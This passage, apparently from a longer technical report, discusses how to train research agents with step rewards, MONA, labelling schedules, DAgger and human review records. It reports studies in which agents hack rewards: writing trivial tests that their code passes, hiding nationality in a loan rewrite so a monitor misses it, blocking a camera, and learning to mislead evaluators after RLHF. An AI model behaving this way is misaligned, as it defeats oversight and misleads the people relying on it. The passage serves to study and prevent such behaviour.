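- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
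- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive at scale.
- The model being trained learns to exploit the reward model. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that the designers wouldn't want.

The first problem is smaller for the research report because each stage ends in a deliverable, but the other two remain. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that learned reward models can give high scores to wrong solutions that read fluently. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that training directly on such scores can teach a model to exploit quirks of the reward model without improving its reasoning.

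Rewards for checkable outcomes have since become a standard way to train agents, especially in programming, where tests can check the code. They are less suitable for a task like writing a report on the four-day working week, because no program can check whether the report's conclusion is right. DeepSeek's researchers found the same limit with open-ended writing and used reward models there despite the risk.

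### Step rewards for agents

An agent's action is harder to judge than a line of algebra. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) points out that many actions prove right or wrong only later. For example, a source search can look thorough until data extraction shows that half of the papers don't report turnover. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers therefore often estimate an action's value from how the run turned out.

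Mistakes in agents' runs are also harder to locate. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for their final judgment of a piece of work, then tested whether they had learned to find the first wrong step. On agents' runs, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, less than in mathematics. According to the paper, the gain was smaller because agents often fail by leaving something out or gathering too little evidence, so no single step is clearly wrong.

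Even so, step rewards have done well in recent controlled comparisons. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, trained agents on tasks with images, such as reading text in a series of pictures and later identifying the picture that contained a certain word. A program divides each task into subgoals and checks the evidence for each one. The reward for an action is

change in the share of verified subgoals − (1 / number of subgoals, if the action was an error).

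With the ten stages as subgoals, the agent would earn 0.1 for each newly verified stage. If the extracted table later proved wrong, the agent would lose the credit for it and for every stage that depends on it. It couldn't earn anything by undoing and repeating a stage. A version that rewarded finished subgoals again at every step did 3.2 points worse.

After training with rewards for subgoals, the larger of two agents completed 60.0% of 200 tasks with every subgoal verified, compared with 48.5% after GRPO training on final answers with the same budget. The smaller agent completed 20.5%, compared with 15.5%. This measure favours the method that trained on subgoals, but the larger agent also gave more correct final answers with that method (67.5% against 58.0%). With 200 tasks, chance could explain the smaller agent's gain but probably not the larger one's. Chen and colleagues also changed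 how training weights individual actions, so the subgoal rewards may not account for the whole difference.

*AttnSR* (2026) uses the agent's own attention, the internal weights that show which earlier text influenced its output, to decide which steps should share in the final reward. This requires neither a program that checks subgoals nor a separate reward model. Success on simulated household tasks rose from 91.2% to 97.1%. Giving more rewards would not have been enough, because the benefit depended on which steps received them.

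For the research report, the closest design is probably *FaithMed* (2026), which trains models to answer medical questions from published evidence. A judge scores the opening step on how well the model frames the question, each search on how well it finds evidence, and the steps after a search on how well the model appraises and applies that evidence. A team could likewise write separate criteria for screening, extraction and analysis. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the judge where possible with programmed checks, which are harder to fool.

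Step and outcome rewards can also conflict, as *RSPO* (2026) warns. An agent might earn ten good stage scores and still reach the wrong conclusion. One solution is to combine the two rewards. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* does this by adding adjusted step scores to a reward for the final answer. The step scores still distinguish between attempts when all of them succeed or all fail, where plain GRPO would provide no training signal.

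These results may not hold for the largest models, because the agents in ViStep-RL and AttnSR were small, with at most about 7 billion weights. *The Horizon Gap* cites a study in which small models benefited from rewards that changed in stages over training, while larger ones learned faster with a simpler, dense reward.

### MONA: approval without credit for later results

Scoring each stage separately doesn't stop an agent from gaming the scores, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds them up. Suppose a reviewer scores each of ten stages from 0 to 1, starting with the plan. An honest plan earns 0.9, but the question is hard and the other nine stages average 0.6, for a total of 6.3. A plan that quietly narrows the question earns only 0.7, but the easier work that follows averages 0.9, for a total of 8.8. Training would favour the second plan even though the reviewer preferred the first.

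Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training each step only on its own reward. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training chooses an action to maximise its immediate reward plus all later rewards. MONA chooses it to maximise

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer considers useful. In the example, the honest plan wins by 0.9 to 0.7.

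The Google DeepMind researchers tested MONA in three settings and gave both methods the same rewards.

- In a programming task, an agent wrote tests from a description and then code to pass them. A language model judged whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and code that passed them but failed better ones. MONA's agent earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.
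- In a loan task, an agent rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the "right" decision. Under ordinary training, the agent hid the nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely caught this. MONA's agent made decisions that didn't depend on nationality, and they were about as good as they could be without it.
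- In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training led it to block the camera and push in two. MONA's agent pushed in one.

MONA gives up some performance in return. An agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see why it would work. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on then-current systems, because monitoring was still likely to catch reward hacking before it did serious harm. Agents have become far more capable since then.

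A compromise is to let training count rewards a few steps ahead. In the grid world, a longer horizon made cheating more likely, but the agent needed some lookahead to perform well when the approval scores were noisy. The evidence for language models comes only from two-step tasks, so how much MONA would reduce performance in a ten-stage task is unknown.

MONA also requires the overseer to judge each step before seeing its results, by whether it looks useful. In one version of the loan experiment, approval for a rewritten application instead depended on how well a frozen copy of the model then decided the case, and the agent went back to hiding nationality in its text.

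This conflicts with the argument that many of an agent's actions can be judged only later. A late verdict on the source search is more accurate, because by then the reviewer knows whether the papers contained usable data. But it also rewards the agent for anything it did to make the later stages look good. For training, a reasonable compromise is to use late evidence that the agent can't easily influence, such as an independent search that found papers the agent had missed. A reviewer's approval at a gate, before the next stage exists, already meets MONA's condition, but the developer still has to keep later scores from affecting the rewards for earlier stages.

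### Spreading a fixed number of labels over training

Suppose the team can afford 400 labels on stages while the agent writes 100 training reports. An even schedule labels four stages per report. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a decreasing rate instead. People compared pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of agents playing computer games or moving simulated robots, and a reward model learned from their choices. For the robots, the labelling rate after T time steps was proportional to

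2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000),

so it had halved after two million steps and fallen to a quarter after six million.

The team can apply the same curve to the 100 reports by labeling 10 × 25/(n + 25) stages per report after n reports. It would label all ten stages at the start, five after 25 reports and two by the end, for a total of about 400 labels. The first 25 reports would get 173 labels and the last 25 would get 56, compared with 100 for each group if the labels were spread evenly.

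Early labels help because the reward model starts untrained and every later update depends on it. A reason to keep some labels until the end is that a reward model trained on the agent's early work becomes less reliable as training pushes the agent towards work unlike those early examples. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, one agent playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies.

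Later research gives little support for varying the labelling rate in elaborate ways. PEBBLE, a method that Lee, Smith and Abbeel published in 2021, updates the reward model regularly and then rescores all the agent's stored experience, so that the agent doesn't learn from outdated scores. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark from an overlapping group, used simulated teachers to test PEBBLE with labelling rates that changed over training, and found little advantage over an even rate in most tasks. For the research agent, an even schedule is a sensible default, with extra labels at the start if the reward model has no earlier data.

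It is less clear how often a reward model needs retraining. In early trials, Uesato and colleagues found that retraining it after every round made no significant difference for models that had started from human-written solutions. DeepSeek's researchers used reward models of people's preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. These results are compatible if a short period of training leaves the agent's work similar to the work the reward model was trained on.

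The team can measure how stale the reward model is by having people label a fresh random sample of the agent's work. If the model agreed with 90 of 100 earlier labels but agrees with only 75 of 100 new ones, it needs new data before training continues.

Choosing what to label can matter more than choosing when. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers "convincing" wrong solutions, which the current reward model rated highly although the final answer was wrong. If the answer check was right, each of these solutions revealed a mistake by the reward model. In a simulation, each label from a mixture of 80% such solutions and 20% other convincing ones was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. If that held for the research agent, 400 labels chosen this way would be as useful as 1,040 random ones. The team would start with reports that the reward model rated highly but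 in which a client later found an error.

### Learning from a person who takes over

A reviewer can also show the agent what to do instead of scoring what it did. The simplest method is to train the agent on complete expert demonstrations, but these don't show it how to recover from its own mistakes. If the agent leaves duplicate rows in a table, it faces a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, and further mistakes become more likely. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the task's length.

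DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), a method from 2011, reduces this to growth in proportion to length. It works in rounds:

1. The agent and a teacher share the work, and the teacher takes each turn with probability β.
2. For every situation that arises, the teacher records what it would have done.
3. The developer adds these records to all earlier ones and retrains the agent.
4. β falls towards zero, so the agent increasingly learns from situations it got into by itself.

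*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to two small programming agents, with a larger model as the teacher. The agents then tried to fix 466 real software problems.

| Training | Smaller agent | Larger agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO on test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Complete demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Agent works alone, teacher grades every word | 23.4% | 26.2% |
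| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The lead of about four points over the next-best method could be due to chance for either agent alone, but it appeared for both. GRPO's poor result isn't a fair comparison, because GRPO used only 293 training tasks while the other methods drew on 2,338.

A human teacher couldn't label every turn. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tested ways to reduce the teacher's cost, again using models as teachers. The teacher took over from the agent at a random point and continued for a few turns. On command-line tasks, three-turn takeovers beat the best agent trained on complete demonstrations by 5.4 percentage points and cut the teacher's cost by 83%. On a question-answering test, two-turn takeovers gained 0.5 points and cut the cost by 20%. Single-turn takeovers did worse, perhaps because one turn was too short to show how to recover from a mistake.

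Having the teacher take over only in runs that had failed also cut the cost of the teacher by 30% to 42%, with accuracy almost as high as when the teacher took over in every run. Reinforcement learning needed four to six times as much computing as one-turn takeovers to reach the same accuracy on the question-answering test.

The saving from short takeovers should partly apply to people. A model has to process the agent's whole history before its first turn, and later turns add little processing. A person also has to catch up first, so correcting only one action wastes most of that effort. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that constantly switching control makes it hard for experts to correct robots. Methods such as HG-DAgger, which let the expert decide when to take over and hand back control, tend to work well. In the research report, a reviewer who finds an error in the extracted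 data might therefore correct the table and write the first few cleaning steps before handing back control.

Other versions let the system decide when to ask. According to *TubeDAgger* (2025), SafeDAgger uses a safety predictor to reduce requests, and EnsembleDAgger compares several models and asks when they are uncertain. ThriftyDAgger asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or success looks unlikely, and sets its thresholds so that the share of requests matches a budget the supervisor can handle. With a budget of 2% of actions, the research agent would ask about six times in 300 actions. In ThriftyDAgger's user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing another task, and both the people and the robots did better than with the next-best method.

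These methods target moments when the agent is in trouble, but help isn't always useful then. *When and What to Teach* (2026), a method for agents that use websites, estimates from past results whether the teacher could solve the current problem. If the published literature doesn't answer the client's question, a reviewer can't show the agent how to find an answer there, and the team should save that intervention for another report.

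### Using review records as training data

A team that runs gates soon has hundreds of verdicts and corrections. Schemes such as the Digital Apprentice are designed to learn from them, and teams that use off-the-shelf models can do something similar by adding corrected examples to the agent's instructions. But people made these records to protect particular reports, and training on them causes three problems.

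Step feedback can tie the agent to methods the reviewer recognises. DeepSeek's researchers skipped human-written reasoning in their first experiment because they suspected it would limit what the model could discover. A reviewer who always screens papers by hand might reject a sound statistical method for screening, and training would then remove it. But people can recognise many good methods they wouldn't have thought of, since judging a plan is easier than writing one. A client may also need to understand the method before relying on the result. Feedback records are more useful if they separate "this is wrong" from "I would have done it differently". Lightman and colleagues allowed a neutral label for steps that were valid but poor or misleading. A team could train on the clear errors and leave out preferences, or use them only for the client who holds them.

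The second problem is that an agent can learn to please the reviewer. MONA doesn't prevent this, because an agent can flatter or impress the overseer in a single step. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human approval made a model better at convincing evaluators but not at answering correctly. The evaluators, who had only a few minutes per answer, accepted wrong answers more often after the model was trained this way.

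Reviewers who miss errors can cause the same problem even when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stage deliverables each contain a serious error, and reviewers can see only 20 of these errors. They then record the other 30 faulty deliverables as good. If training removes three quarters of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, 35 errors remain.

| | Before training | After training |
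|---|---|---|
| Visible errors per 1,000 deliverables | 20 | 5 |
| Hidden errors | 30 | 30 |
| True error rate | 5% | 3.5% |
| Correction rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Detection probability | 40% | 14% |

The agent has improved, but by much less than the correction rate suggests, and the reviews have become worse at finding the remaining errors. A team that trains on its reviews therefore has to measure detection again after training. It should keep its seeded checks out of the training data, or the agent may learn to avoid the errors that the team uses to test its reviewers. Quick approvals of single commands are especially poor training data, because testers approved most of the dangerous commands. An approval is a better label when the reviewer compared the work with its sources.

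The third problem is that corrections from deployment are a biased sample of the agent's work. In the earlier example, an automated check flags 20 of 100 reports, and the team reviews all 20 and a random ten of the other 80. It finds 15 flawed reports in the first group and three in the second, so 60% of the reviewed reports are flawed. A reward model trained on these 30 records would predict far too many errors. The team can correct this by weighting each record by one over its chance of review. Each of the ten random reports then counts as eight, and the share of flawed reports becomes (15 + 3 × 8)/100 = 39%, close to the true 40%. The weights work only if every report had some chance of review and someone recorded that chance. Unreviewed work has no label, and a team shouldn't count it as approved.

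The same bias does less harm when the agent imitates the corrections. Corrections show how to recover from situations the agent gets into, which is the kind of data DAgger tries to collect. Takeovers limited to failed runs also worked nearly as well as takeovers in all runs. A reward model is more sensitive to the mix of examples. Lightman and colleagues avoided training their outcome reward model only on their human-labelled solutions, because they had deliberately chosen so many wrong ones. A team can therefore use nearly all of its careful corrections as demonstrations, but should build a reward model mainly from randomly chosen reviews or from records with known weights.

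A verdict without its context is nearly useless for either purpose. The record needs to include the agent's work up to that point, the corrected version, the reason for the correction and what triggered the review. It also needs to include the model version, because the current agent may no longer make a mistake that was corrected two models ago.
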